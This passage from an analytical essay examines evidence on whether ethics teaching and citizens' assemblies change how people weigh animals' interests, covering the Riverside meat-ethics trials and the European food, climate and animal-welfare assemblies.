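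*Do ethics classes influence student behavior* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) describes a trial in four large introductory philosophy courses, with 1,332 students in all. Graduate teaching assistants led weekly discussion groups of up to 25 students. For one week, about half the groups discussed the ethics of meat and the rest discussed the ethics of giving to charity. The lecturers did not cover either topic.

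Students in the meat groups had to read Rachels and then spent 50 minutes discussing his argument. Their teaching assistants also sent them a link to *What Came Before*, an optional 11-minute film that advocates vegetarianism and includes footage from factory farms. Students in the charity groups did the equivalent with an article by Singer, which argues that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when it could save lives, and a talk on hunger.

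About a week later, students could earn a little extra credit by answering an anonymous questionnaire on four moral topics, including meat. The university's dining service and its card supplier also gave the researchers records of students' purchases with their student cards, with code numbers in place of names. The students did not know about this.

### Seven purchases in a hundred

The records covered 13,642 purchases by 495 students. Many were for coffee or crisps, which rarely contain meat whether or not the buyer eats it, so the researchers focused on purchases of at least $4.99, the price of a cheeseburger. Before the discussions, 51.6 per cent of these purchases contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, 45.3 per cent did in the meat group and 51.9 per cent in the charity group.

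The meat group's figure fell by 6.3 percentage points, or 12 per cent of its starting level. If it would otherwise have risen slightly, as the charity group's did, the effect was 6.6 points, or about 13 per cent, which is roughly one meat purchase in eight. Counting purchases of every size, the meat group's figure fell from 28.1 to 24.8 per cent, while the charity group's rose from 27.9 to 28.7.

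The change in the odds of buying meat is roughly 0.14 standard deviations on the scale that Green and colleagues used to pool the persuasion trials, twice the average effect in those trials.

Schwitzgebel and his co-authors looked for students who had become vegetarian and found hardly any. Of the 38 frequent customers who bought little meat after the discussion, only two were clearly vegetarian, and one of them had been vegetarian from the start. The reduction came from many students eating a bit less meat. It showed no sign of fading, but most students' records ended within two months of the discussion.

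The opinions changed more. In the meat group, 43 per cent agreed at least slightly that "eating the meat of factory farmed animals is unethical", compared with 29 per cent in the charity group, and 37 per cent thought they should feel guilty about eating it, compared with 25 per cent. The groups differed less on whether they planned to choose other food when it was available (42 per cent compared with 37).

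These are large differences for one article and one class. About one student in seven seems to have been persuaded that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. But 57 per cent of the meat group did not agree a week after reading an article arguing for this view and none against it.

### What opting in and missing data could do

The purchase result rests on fewer meals than the total of 13,642 purchases suggests. After the discussion, the meat group made only about 930 purchases of $4.99 or more. About 420 of these contained meat, compared with about 480 at the group's earlier rate, so the main finding depends on a difference of roughly 60 purchases. Only 163 of the group's 602 students made a purchase of that size both before and after the discussion.

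Students dropped out of the data at several points:

- The analysis left out 174 students who missed their discussion. Teaching assistants had emailed the readings beforehand, so a student who didn't want to hear the case against meat could have stayed away. This would make the remaining group look more persuadable than students in general.
- Only students who paid by card appear in the receipts, and only at restaurants that recorded the items. A new vegetarian who moved to a salad bar outside the system would vanish, which would hide part of the effect. A student who went off campus for hamburgers would also vanish, and would make the effect look bigger.
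- A purchase without meat might be a vegetarian meal, but it might be several bottles of water. If students bought the same number of burgers and more snacks, the share of purchases with meat would fall although nobody had eaten less of it.

None of this creates a difference between the groups unless it affected them differently, and their purchases were nearly identical before the discussions. The method of assignment worries me more. In spring the researchers paired groups at the same hour and let enrolment fill them evenly, which is close to random, but they could not do this in autumn. Each teaching assistant also taught only one topic, and only nine of them taught the meat material. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27 per cent among one assistant's students to 59 per cent among another's. The analysis accounted for repeated purchases by the same student but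 not for students sharing an assistant, so the p-values make the result look more certain than it is.

The researchers had planned a cleaner measure, giving every student a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant with attractive vegan dishes, but only a third of the students used it. Eighteen of 185 in the meat group and 18 of 188 in the charity group bought a meal without meat, so about 90 per cent of each group ate meat.

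How much this conflicts with the receipts depends on how the effect carries over to a place where nearly everybody orders meat. If the class cut meat purchases by 12 per cent everywhere, the meat group's figure should have dropped to about 79 per cent, which the voucher data rule out. If the class changed the odds of choosing meat by the same factor as in the receipts, the figure would have dropped by only two or three points, and the test was too small to detect a drop of that size.

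A third of the meat group watched all of the optional film, and 54 per cent of them agreed that factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 38 per cent of those who watched none. The film may have persuaded them, or students who already disliked factory farming may have been more willing to watch it. Among students who skipped their group's video, agreement was 11 points higher in the meat group than in the charity group, so the film cannot fully explain the difference between the groups.

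### Argument and footage

In autumn 2019, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer ran a second trial to separate the effect of the argument from that of the film, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). Students in three more Riverside courses read Rachels and held the 50-minute discussion. In about half the discussion groups, the teaching assistant opened with the same 11-minute film, and only one student left the room. The other groups saw no film, and the assistant tried to keep the discussion fairly unemotional. After excluding absentees and one group whose film had no sound, the trial had 730 participants. They answered the questionnaire in the first week of term and again a few days after the discussion.

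Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent. The film made no difference to this, with agreement rising from 35 to 51 per cent with it and from 37 to 56 per cent without it. At the end of the class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The pledge rate was 36 per cent with the film and 41 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Results from four earlier courses were mixed, with somewhat more pledges after the film. Across all seven courses and 104 discussion groups, the average pledge rate was 41 per cent with the film and 38 per cent without it, a difference that could also be due to chance.

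The receipts suggest that the film may have had more effect on what students bought. The table gives the share of purchases containing meat, before and after, in both trials.

| Group | All purchases | Purchases of $4.99 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, studied meat | 28.1% → 24.8% | 51.6% → 45.3% |
| 2017, studied charity | 27.9% → 28.7% | 51.6% → 51.9% |
| 2019, read Rachels and saw film | 29.6% → 20.9% | 51.4% → 36.7% |
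| 2019, read Rachels, no film | 29.8% → 25.1% | 50.0% → 46.8% |
| 2019, not in the courses | 30.7% → 30.4% | 52.0% → 53.0% |

For larger purchases, the drop was nearly 15 points with the film and 3 points without, and the smaller drop could easily be due to chance. But only 113 of the 730 students used their cards at the right places, and the two groups' margins of error overlap a great deal. Schwitzgebel and colleagues conclude that students buy less meat even without the film. The data are consistent with that, but also with the film having an effect several times larger than the argument's.

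So an argument and a calm discussion were enough to change what students said about meat, which fits Singer's theory better than Haidt's. But this doesn't cleanly test reason against emotion, because Rachels describes the suffering of farm animals at some length, and reading about it can horrify people. That may also be why the footage added so little here, when BUAV's film had upset the British participants in the 2013 dialogue so much. They had seen nothing like it before, whereas the students had just read about much the same things.

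The trial also had no group that read Rachels without discussing him, so it cannot separate the effect of the information from the effect of discussion.

### What the missing control group costs

Every student in the 2019 trial studied the ethics of meat, so there was no control group for the overall change in opinion, although this does not affect the comparison between students who saw the film and those who did not. Students answered the first questionnaire at the start of term and the second five or six weeks later. In between, they had begun a philosophy course, made friends and perhaps developed other concerns, all of which may have influenced their opinions. Answering the same questions twice may also have changed some answers.

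Among Riverside students who had not yet been taught about the subject, 29 per cent of the 2017 charity group thought factory-farmed meat unethical, compared with 37 per cent of the 2019 students. This 8-point gap gives a rough idea of how much baselines can vary, and it is about half the size of the 17-point rise in 2019. The rise probably reflects the teaching, because the 2017 trial found a 14-point difference against a control group. Without that trial, the 2019 rise would be no stronger as evidence than the before-and-after figures from Ryan's online study of pig housing.

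The researchers did have a comparison group for the receipts, made up of 226 students who were not in the three courses but had student numbers next to those of the card users. Their purchases hardly changed. However, they had not signed up for philosophy, so they were not a control group randomly chosen from the same courses.

### A lecture without animals

The economists Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante ran a similar trial with ten economics classes at Occidental College in Los Angeles, but without any arguments about animals. Half of the classes heard a talk of about 55 minutes on how meat production damages the climate and on the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. The other half heard a talk on economic inequality. The economists then examined 49,289 lunches and dinners that 215 of the students bought over the school year.

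According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues' summary of the 2020 paper, meat fell from about 58 to about 54 per cent of the treatment group's purchases, then slowly returned to about its old level by the end of the year. The control group stayed between 65 and 67 per cent throughout. Because only ten classes were assigned, the control group happened to buy more meat from the start, and this initial gap was larger than the effect.

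In 2023 the same economists reported in a three-year follow-up that students who had heard the talk were still buying less meat. That is hard to reconcile with a return to the old level within the first year. If the follow-up is right, the effects of a lecture on climate and health lasted far longer than those of the pamphlet about animals in Haile, Jalil and colleagues' trial. This shows that students will eat less meat without anyone mentioning animals, but not that climate and health are better reasons to give people, because a lecture is a much more intensive intervention than a pamphlet.

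### Whether a meatless lunch reveals a moral view

The Occidental result makes it hard to infer students' moral views from what they buy. Teaching reduced meat purchases by similar amounts at both schools, about 4 points at Occidental and 6 at Riverside, but only the Riverside classes dealt with what people owe to animals. A student who buys less meat may be thinking of animals, the climate or her weight.

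Even at Riverside, opinions and purchases were only loosely linked. In the 2017 trial, the correlation between agreeing that factory-farmed meat is unethical and the share of purchases with meat was −0.13, so opinion accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in purchases. Some of that weakness comes from poor measurement, since many students had only a few recorded purchases and a chocolate bar counted as meatless. The link was clearer in 2019. After the discussion, meat was in 35 per cent of the larger purchases by students who thought factory-farmed meat unethical and 50 per cent of those by other students.

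Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest several ways teaching could change what students buy without changing their moral beliefs. A student who has long thought factory farming wrong might start ordering the vegetarian dish on Tuesdays, and another might find ham less appetising.

The questionnaire is better evidence about moral views. A student who agrees that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical has accepted something like Level 3, at least on paper, because that judgement asks people to give up something they like. But the questionnaire doesn't show whether S or w changed, because the researchers, like the organisers of the juries, did not ask people to judge the same imaginary case before and after. Reading Rachels could have changed either, since he both describes farms and argues about what they justify.

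### Other explanations

**Teaching assistants.** In 2017 vegetarians led all the discussion groups on meat, because the assistants chose their topics. A likeable young vegetarian teacher might influence students more than the Rachels reading does. But students can cut back without a vegetarian teacher. In 2019 most of the assistants ate meat, and meat still fell from 28 to 23 per cent of purchases among students of the meat-eaters, compared with 30 to 23 per cent among students of the vegetarians.

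Teachers who announced their diet had some influence on what students said and pledged. Across the seven courses, 39 per cent of students pledged when their assistant had said he or she was vegetarian, compared with 22 per cent when the assistant had said he or she ate meat. Assistants chose whether to disclose their diet, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Students also influenced each other. In one class, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, and others seemed to follow. In 2019, pledge rates ranged from 5 per cent in one group to 79 per cent in another.

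The reading list included no article in defence of eating meat, though the teaching assistants raised objections in the discussion. Schwitzgebel and colleagues argue that philosophers who write on the subject broadly agree that it would be better for typical North Americans to eat less factory-farmed meat. That may justify the reading list as teaching, but the imbalance is a weakness in a test of what people think after hearing both sides. The farm juries had the opposite weakness.

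But one-sided articles don't always persuade students. Those who read Singer's argument against luxury spending were less inclined afterwards to say they would avoid it than students who had read Rachels on meat. They may have resented being lectured, or seen for the first time how much Singer was asking of them. Rachels's article, used in the same format, did move students toward his conclusion. A trial that gave some groups Rachels and others a good defence of meat-eating would show how much depends on the choice of article.

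The results are hard to explain by students wanting to please the philosophy department, even though they could guess which answers it hoped for because it had assigned Rachels. The questionnaires were anonymous, and the charity students evidently did not feel obliged to agree with their reading. The 2017 receipts are even harder to explain this way, because students did not know anyone was looking at their lunch purchases.

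The receipts from 2019 are harder to interpret. Before asking for pledges, the assistants read out a statement that the research concerned the effect of philosophy teaching on students' opinions and food choices. A third of those who later answered the questionnaire said they had taken the pledge and kept it. The pledge was an extra push toward eating less meat that the 2017 students did not have, and it could account for part of the larger drop.

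The Riverside students signed up for introductory philosophy without knowing that meat would come up, and 90 per cent of those in the 2017 analysis answered the questionnaire. In that respect they are a better sample than a jury whose members knew the subject when they accepted the invitation.

The Riverside students were young Californians, many of whom had probably heard the case for vegetarianism before. The researchers chose the topic partly because they expected students' opinions on it to be unstable. A sixty-year-old farmer, or a parent feeding a family on a small budget, has more to lose by accepting Rachels's conclusion and has had longer to settle on a different view. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has suggested that ethics professors behave like their colleagues because philosophy had already changed them as much as it ever would when they were undergraduates. If he is right, a class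 like the one at Riverside reaches people at the age when they are easiest to influence, and the same 50 minutes would influence middle-aged jurors less.

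## Citizens' assemblies on food and climate, 2016–2024

The Riverside trials tested students, most of them young, but citizens' assemblies also include older people. Members of a Swiss assembly on food policy in 2022 were between 20 and 79 years old and spent almost six months on the subject. Between 2016 and 2024, at least six national assemblies in Europe dealt with food or farming, and each recommended something that would affect farm animals. Governments and organisers had asked them about greenhouse gases, health or food quality rather than about animals, so members could vote for changes that would spare a great many animals without considering what people owe to animals.

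### What each assembly recommended

| Assembly | Members | Meetings | Recommendation closest to meat or animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2016–18 | 99 | Two weekends on climate | A tax on greenhouse gases from farming, with rewards for farmers who store carbon (89%) |
| France, 2019–20 | 150 | Seven sessions | A vegetarian choice every day in public canteens |
| Climate Assembly UK, 2020 | 108 | Six weekends | A cut of 20 to 40 per cent in meat and dairy, made voluntarily |
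| Switzerland, 2022 | 85 at the start, 67 at the end | Eleven | Measures to promote a balanced diet with more plant foods |
| Germany, 2023–24 | 160 at the start, 113 at the final vote | Nine | Lower VAT on plant foods, and a levy on animal products to pay for better welfare |
| Poland, 2024 | 58 at the first weekend, 52 at the second | Two weekends | Welfare checks on farms (80.8%) and a planet-friendly diet in school canteens (82.7%) |

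The Irish assembly, which had earlier discussed abortion, considered in autumn 2017 how the state could make Ireland a leader in tackling climate change. Its members did not ask anyone to eat less meat. The tax they backed would fall mostly on beef and dairy, because cattle produce most of Ireland's farm emissions, but under the same recommendation the revenue would be spent on climate-friendly farming. The 89 per cent who voted for it were therefore supporting a package that gave farmers some of the money back.

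The French convention was asked how to cut the country's emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Members voted on their 149 measures in bundles, so there is no separate vote share for the vegetarian choice. Climate Assembly UK, which six parliamentary committees commissioned, considered how Britain should reach net zero emissions by 2050. Only about a third of its members considered food and farming. They wanted people to eat less meat and dairy, and stressed that this should happen through education rather than compulsion.

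The Polish assembly has the best record of exact wording and votes. It considered how to ensure that by 2030 the food eaten in Poland is of high quality and produced in an environmentally friendly way. *Citizens' Assembly on Food Policy*, a report by RIFS, a sustainability institute in Potsdam that helped organise the assembly, lists all 32 recommendations that passed the 80 per cent threshold. None explicitly called for eating less meat, though one called for "promoting a planet-friendly diet in school canteens", which may mean less meat.

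Animals come up in a recommendation on food inspections. The assembly called for more quality control of conventional food at every stage, including "respect for animal welfare" on farms, and gave compulsory grazing and a ban on genetically modified feed as examples. If all 52 members voted, 42 supported the recommendation, and it would have failed with one fewer. By contrast, 96.2 per cent backed tighter limits on pesticides, antibiotics and other residues harmful to people.

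Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, set up its first citizens' assembly in May 2023 under the title "Nutrition in transition: between private matter and state responsibilities". According to Deutscher Bundestag's *Empfehlungen an den Deutschen Bundestag* (2024), members met six times online and three times in person between September and January. They first voted for or against each proposal, and only proposals supported by at least half of those present went on to the final list of nine.

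One of the nine recommendations was a levy on animal products, with the money reserved for improving the animals' lives. Another was a compulsory state label covering animal welfare, health and climate. Speck and Hennes (2024), of the Wuppertal Institute, report in *Die Empfehlungen des Bürgerrats „Ernährung im Wandel“ sind vielversprechend und ambitioniert* that a large majority also backed new VAT rates, with a low rate for plant foods. They welcome the recommendations as very concrete and mostly in line with current scientific advice.

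Members of Switzerland's Bürger:innenrat für Ernährungspolitik drafted 137 recommendations, and 126 won a majority, according to the assembly's official report, *Empfehlungen für die Schweizer Ernährungspolitik*. The report's sixteen chapters include one on a balanced diet with more plant foods and one on ethics. Because more than nine in ten drafts succeeded, a majority vote in this assembly shows little about how strongly members felt. In Poland, too, even the least popular proposal won 44 per cent.

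### The reasons members gave

In Ireland, France and Britain, the reason for changing farming or diet was to cut emissions, as the assemblies' questions required. The best evidence of what else members considered comes from Britain. In *Citizens' Climate Assemblies*, Cherry, Capstick and colleagues (2021) analysed recordings of the members' discussions and identified nine conditions that a policy had to meet to be acceptable. Four concerned the climate and nature: cutting carbon, acting urgently, encouraging innovation and protecting wildlife. Five concerned good government: protecting jobs, showing leadership and earning trust, leaving people free to choose, treating them fairly and keeping change affordable.

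This list does not include farm animals. "Wildlife" comes closest, but someone can want to save the curlew without having a view on how farmers keep hens. The nine conditions condense many hours of discussion about every part of the economy, so members may well have mentioned animal welfare when they discussed food. It did not come up often enough across all the topics to become one of the conditions.

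Polish members mainly wanted wholesome food, and the examples in their recommendation on animal welfare fit that reading. A ban on genetically modified feed has no obvious benefit for cows but may reassure people who drink their milk, while compulsory grazing could benefit either. In Switzerland, the recommendations on sugar were based on health. Members also voted by 83.1 per cent for labels that trace a product's origins, including what the animals ate. *Ziele und Empfehlungen*, a table of results from DemoSCOPE, the company that recruited the members, illustrates this concern with the origin of feed using a packet of pork fillet whose label would mention soya from Brazil.

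The reason for the German levy is different. Shoppers would pay a little more so that animals live better, which puts the levy at the bottom of Level 3, beside the Californian and Massachusetts votes on cages. It would not close farms or reduce the number of animals except by raising prices.

The Scottish Government's *Citizens' forums, and attitudes to agriculture, environment and rural priorities* reports that members of both Scottish forums on farming policy raised animal welfare without prompting, as a key principle that should guide that policy. In a related survey, 39 per cent of respondents chose better welfare standards as an important priority for farm funding, and welfare was the factor they named most often as influencing their food purchases.

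People interviewed for the same study meant different things by "animal welfare." One felt guilty about killing lambs for food. Another liked the idea of farms that massage their animals and play them music, because this makes better meat. People who ate halal or kosher food talked about welfare in terms of religious rules on cleanliness and slaughter. All of them could count as supporters of stricter standards, but only the first clearly cared about the animal for its own sake.

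Since the Scottish forums raised the subject unprompted, members probably arrived already concerned about animals. That is good evidence for Level 1, and some evidence for Level 2, among ordinary people thinking about farm policy, but it is hardly evidence that deliberation increased their concern. The researchers also noticed that participants showed little awareness of the existing welfare rules, so some of those asking for better standards may have been asking for rules that Scotland already had.

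### Voluntary change, rules and taxes

The assemblies differed considerably on whether to require change. British members preferred voluntary changes in diet. The French measure left diners free to choose but obliged canteens to offer a vegetarian dish. Irish members wanted a tax on farmers' emissions, and German members wanted a levy, different tax rates and a compulsory label. Most of the Polish recommendations were for education, subsidies and inspections. Polish members wanted strict rules on residues and labelling, and encouragement for farmers who go organic.

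The assemblies' designs may explain as much of the difference between the British and German results as any greater reluctance among British members to let the state intervene in what people eat. According to Cherry and colleagues, experts wrote most of the British policy options in advance and members then judged them, while French members wrote their own measures in working groups. Cherry and colleagues also think assemblies bring out concerns about cost, freedom and convenience more than other research does. In other settings, people care just as much about fairness and responsibility.

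The Swiss votes on sugar allow a cleaner comparison because the same members voted on a mild and a strict way of reaching one goal. A "no added sugar" label won 79.7 per cent support, and a law on the matter won 64.4 per cent. These percentages fit 59 voters, with 47 supporting the label and 38 the law, so about nine people who liked the aim did not want to make it law. New Haven residents had shown a similar pattern when they became more supportive of sharing tax revenue but less supportive of compulsion. A voluntary cut in meat that members approve might lose a similar share of its support if it came with a ration or a steep tax, though sugar is much less central than meat to most people's idea of a meal.

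The four levels depend more on why someone supports a rule than on how strict it is. Someone who backs a tax on farm emissions to protect the climate may not care about cows, just as the voter who opposed cages because of salmonella may not have cared about hens. A member who favours voluntary change may think that animals matter a great deal but that governments shouldn't tell people what to eat.

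### How the question shapes the answer

Commissioners choose the question a citizens' assembly answers, and that choice can settle much of the answer in advance. Germany's federal environment agency, for example, started a nationwide citizens' process with the environment ministry on how to raise the consumption of plant foods (Umweltbundesamt, 2026). Participants could decide on the means, but the organisers had already fixed the goal, so a recommendation in favour of plant foods would be almost no evidence of whether the public wants to eat more of them.

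Organisers also influence an assembly through what they show members. At the German assembly's last weekend, members had 90 minutes to walk round stands displaying twelve draft recommendations, each with comments from a scientific advisory board, according to the Deutscher Bundestag. Another stand was for minority topics, and any proposal that attracted at least three people could be developed further. A member could have used it to raise animal rights, but would have had to turn the idea into a policy in a day, whereas the twelve drafts had been developed over months.

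The overlap between the recommendations and scientific advice, which Speck and Hennes praised, may therefore have arisen because members understood the science and agreed with it, or because they adopted what the assembly's experts put to them. Cherry and colleagues argue more generally that no method simply reveals what citizens wish, because organisers' and experts' choices partly shape the recommendations.

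The organisers of the Swiss assembly asked members what policy would give everyone "healthy, sustainable, animal-friendly and fairly produced food" by 2030. They then divided members into ten groups, two each for the environment, the economy, production, health and social questions. Health and sustainability more or less had their own topics, and fairness came under social questions, but no group had animals as its topic.

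For *Breaking with consensus frames*, a master's thesis at ETH Zurich, Mathys (2023) observed the assembly, analysed recordings of the experts' eleven talks and surveyed members three times. He described the talks in terms of frames, the ways speakers select and word a problem so that some solutions look natural. He was particularly interested in consensus frames, the sociological term for words such as "security" that nobody can oppose and that people with opposite aims can all use.

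Mathys found that the experts used "sustainability" throughout the talks without defining it, so a speaker who meant steady harvests and one who meant fewer cattle could appear to agree. He classed eight of the talks as reinforcing present policy. Their speakers worried about feeding a growing population, wanted to adjust farm subsidies and nudge shoppers, and often warned members that the system was complex. The speakers in three more critical talks blamed the industrial logic of farming and proposed, for example, shifting subsidies from meat to plants.

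Only the critical talks, the two on production and the first on social questions, mentioned animal-friendliness. Each group heard an overview of the food system and the talks on its own topic, though members could choose another group's talk in the second round. A member of a health group who stayed with her own topic could finish the experts' programme without hearing anything about animals, although the question she was there to answer included the word "animal-friendly". As Mathys describes them, none of the talks argued that animals have moral standing. Those that mentioned animal welfare presented it as one environmental goal among others, alongside respect for natural cycles.

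Midway through the process, Mathys invited comments on the experts. Of the 32 members who replied, 23 were critical, and 14 of those said a perspective was missing, most often that of farmers. One member wanted to hear the experts debate each other. Polish organisers had done something similar by pairing speakers with different or opposing views and letting members question them together.

Three of the Swiss members complained that the talks leaned towards environmental groups, man-made climate change, or vegetarian, vegan and organic food. To Mathys, who openly favours transforming the food system, the same programme looked like a defence of the present one. His classification rests on one person's reading, but the finding about animals depends less on judgement, because it only requires checking whether a speaker mentioned them.

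### Whether the framing changed minds

Mathys also tried to measure how the framing affected members' reasoning, using the Deliberative Reason Index devised by Simon Niemeyer and Francesco Veri. Members rate a list of statements, such as that Swiss farming is already very sustainable, and rank seven kinds of policy. For every pair of members, the researcher calculates the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings. If a group shares a way of reasoning, any two members should agree about as much on the policies as they do on the statements. The closer the two correlations are, the higher the index. Because the index measures consistency, a group that consistently favoured eating meat would score as well as a group of consistent vegans.

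Among the 17 people who answered all three surveys, the index was 0.25 before the assembly, 0.52 after the learning phase and 0.25 at the end. Support for radically sustainable regulation also rose after the learning phase and fell by the end. Mathys suggests that members adopted the experts' reasoning while listening to them but did not test it, because the vague talk of sustainability gave them nothing to disagree with. In his account, they returned to their own views once they had to write actual policies. He concludes that the assembly had a low potential for transformation, which he attributes to the ambiguous framing, the narrow range of views among members and the organisers' failure to involve researchers in the design.

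If this held up, it would matter for animals, because it would mean that agreement on a pleasant general word can disappear when members have to say who gives up what. But the sample was only 17 people. Without two members whose scores changed sharply, the index went from 0.42 to 0.52 to 0.47, and the final drop could have been chance (p = 0.12). There was no control group, and those who answered all three surveys reported voting in 91 per cent of elections and ballots, compared with average Swiss turnout of about 45 per cent. The finding that the experts hardly mentioned animals is solid, but the explanation of how their framing affected members' thinking is a hypothesis.

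### What nobody measured

The Swiss survey had 42 statements on climate, markets, pollution, farming and justice. Only one was about using animals: "As long as we use animals in agriculture, it cannot be sustainable". It treats the use of animals as a matter of sustainability, so someone who thought that killing pigs was wrong but that pig farms were sustainable would have had to disagree with it. Nothing in the survey concerned members' own diets.

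In Britain, 103 of the 108 members answered surveys at the beginning and end of each weekend, and Cherry and colleagues interviewed 28 of them afterwards. The record here is far better, but the published results are about climate. Concern about it rose modestly, and 45 per cent of members thought the 2050 target date was about right, while 37 per cent thought it was too late. In Poland the organisers report only a survey after the event, in which 44 of 49 people were satisfied or extremely satisfied with the outcome. One member reported shopping differently after the first weekend, but this was not verified.

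Germany's recruiters selected members so that the share of vegetarians and vegans roughly matched the population, which guards against one of the problems with voluntary panels on food. This does not prevent members from dropping out, and the University of Wuppertal counted 113 members at the final vote, about 70 per cent of those drawn.

There seems to be no published survey from the six assemblies or the Scottish forums that compares how members weighed animals' interests before and after deliberating, so the direction of any change is unknown. The farm juries did ask people at the start and end what a good life for an animal would be.

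### What a vote for less meat can show

Defenders of the claim that reflection leads people to include animals in their moral views can draw some support from these assemblies. Citizens drawn by lot, many with little prior knowledge, studied the food system and concluded that their countries should eat less meat or farm differently. Cherry and colleagues note that climate assemblies often go further than opinion polls or politicians' views would lead one to expect, and that members tend to end up favouring less meat. Defenders argue that if people accept this for the climate alone, they would accept at least as much after also hearing about the animals, because another reason for the same conclusion cannot weaken the case.

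Critics can reply that the votes show nothing about moral views. The formula used earlier, B > w × S, makes the reply precise once it includes a term C for the harm to the climate and to health. A person then accepts a practice only if

B > w × S + C

Suppose B is 10 and C is 12. A member who gives animals no weight (w = 0) still rejects the practice, because C alone exceeds B. Another member, for whom w is 3 and S is 2, also rejects it, because C + wS is 18. The assembly records two votes for less meat, but the record doesn't show which member gave weight to animals.

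The reply is correct about w, but the votes do provide some evidence about B. A member who supports less meat for the climate's sake shows that another concern can outweigh her attachment to meat, which is evidence against the idea that people value meat too highly for any argument to move them. This evidence is modest because members can vote for a national cut without changing what they eat that evening, and the persuasion trials showed that saying people should eat less meat is easier than eating less.

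The claim that an extra reason can only help also fails in an important case, when what helps the climate harms animals. Beef causes several times as much greenhouse gas per kilo as chicken. If a beef carcass weighs 300 kilos and a chicken yields 1.5, replacing beef with chicken kilo for kilo cuts emissions but kills 200 chickens in place of each steer. Most of those chickens would spend their lives in the crowded sheds that shocked the Welfare Quality jurors. An assembly that recommended this swap would have met its climate brief while making things much worse for animals, on almost any view that counts chickens.

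That objection applies most strongly to Ireland, France and Britain, where the discussion centred on emissions, but it is too sweeping for the rest. German members asked shoppers to pay for animals' welfare, Polish members narrowly agreed on welfare checks, and Scottish members put animals on the list themselves. These statements are about animals and fall at Levels 1 to 3, with most of the support at Level 2.

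The other assemblies' silence on animals' moral standing does not show that members were indifferent or had rejected the idea, because none of these assemblies was asked about it. In Ireland, France and Britain, the brief gave speakers no occasion to argue for it. Compassion in World Farming, a charity that campaigns against factory farming, sent the Polish assembly a video, one of four from outside organisations, but the programme had no session on animals.

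With one extra question, an assembly's organisers could have tested whether members cared about animals as well as the climate. They could have asked members to choose between two pig farms that produce meat at the same price. One has lower emissions because its pigs never leave a crowded shed, and the other has somewhat higher emissions because its pigs go outdoors. A member who wanted less meat only for the climate should pick the shed. If many of those who had just voted for greener diets picked the outdoor farm, their choice would show concern for the pigs, since concern for the climate could not explain it.

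## Citizens' assemblies on animals, 2023–2026

From 2023, organisers in Norway, England and Wales, the United States and Denmark held deliberations specifically on the treatment of animals. Because members were asked about animals, their requests for fewer pigs or bigger pens are easier to interpret than a climate assembly's vote for less meat. The sponsors were a research project, an animal charity, a university and a state.

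### Trondheim, June 2023

GoodAnimal, a Norwegian research project, brought together residents of Trondheim and five nearby municipalities for a weekend and asked them how to achieve "the best possible animal welfare in agriculture". *Citizens' recommendations on how to improve animal welfare*, a summary by the rural research institute Ruralis, lists eight principles the members agreed on. They held that welfare should be understood from the animal's perspective, that the human role is to look after animals, not rule over them, and that each species' needs deserve respect. Animals should have freedom and independence, enough care, follow-up when they fall ill and, "where justifiable", as much natural behaviour as possible. The most demanding principle was that farmers should keep only as many animals as can behave naturally, without unnecessary stress, injury or illness.

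The first of these principles is unusually good evidence for Level 1. A voter who opposes cages because of salmonella would have no reason to insist on the animal's perspective. Most of the others are Level 2. The limit on numbers could reach Level 3, because a farm that cannot give its present herd a natural life would have to shrink. But members could agree on that limit without agreeing on how much more they would pay for pork, and "where justifiable" does not specify an amount.

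The question presupposed that animal farming would continue and that the animals' welfare should be as good as possible. This left residents no obvious way to say that Norwegian farms were already good enough, or that they should be closed.

The organisers first briefed members on livestock production, animals' needs, the regulations, the inspectors, and the ethics of keeping animals, including animal rights. Members had a second briefing before they worked on the practical questions of regulation, inspection and labelling. Its speakers were a vet from Animalia, the meat industry's research centre; a farmer on the board of Nortura, a farmers' meat cooperative; and a sociologist from the project (Ruralis 2024, in Norwegian). NOAH, an animal rights organisation, was also due to speak but withdrew because of illness, so no animal rights campaigner took part in the session where members turned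 principles into policy. GoodAnimal's researchers handed the recommendations to the Ministry of Agriculture and Food.

### The RSPCA's assembly in England and Wales, 2025

The RSPCA, which had sat on the oversight group for the 2013 dialogue on animal research, commissioned its own citizens' assembly in 2025. The process began with an online forum where anyone could propose ways to make life better for animals. The charity put the ideas into a national poll, and the most popular ones shaped the assembly's agenda. New Citizen Project, a public participation consultancy, then ran the assembly, which had 44 members and met for about 25 hours.

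Eighteen experts spoke to the assembly on farming, pets, wild animals and the moral and legal status of animals, according to RSPCA's *Animal Futures*. The food and climate assemblies had no session on animals' moral and legal status. Members agreed on 15 recommendations, each with at least 75 per cent support. They wanted higher welfare standards on farms, more support for farmers who meet them, welfare labels, wider use of alternative proteins and better enforcement of wildlife law. Their vision for farming included an end to cages. They also wanted to ban shooting animals for sport.

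Most of these recommendations are Level 2. Ending cages is at the bottom of Level 3 if it makes eggs and pork more expensive. A ban on shooting for sport would end a practice but, like the closure of the Massachusetts greyhound tracks, would not require most people to give up anything. Assembly members heard about the moral status of animals but did not recommend legal rights or equal consideration for them.

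The agenda makes the 75 per cent hard to interpret. If 80 per cent of the public already backed an idea in the national poll, 44 people picked at random, without briefing or discussion, would give it at least 33 votes (75 per cent) about 85 times in 100. When an assembly starts from the public's favourite ideas and ends by endorsing them, the endorsement doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, even if the assembly deliberated very well.

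The method also screens out the proposals that matter most for testing whether informed people come to include animals more fully. If they do, some proposals must be unpopular before deliberation and popular afterwards. A proposal such as ending animal farming, which perhaps a tenth of the public supports, would have dropped out at the polling stage. Members could add their own proposals, but these would not have had the preparation that the popular ones received.

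At the end, members rated their likelihood of changing their own behaviour at 6.9 out of 10 on average. The *Good For Us* trials showed that what people say they will eat is weak evidence of what they then eat. This rating is weaker evidence still, because members gave it to the organisers on the last day of an event run for an animal charity. There is no comparison figure for people who did not attend.

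### A course at the University of Washington, 2025

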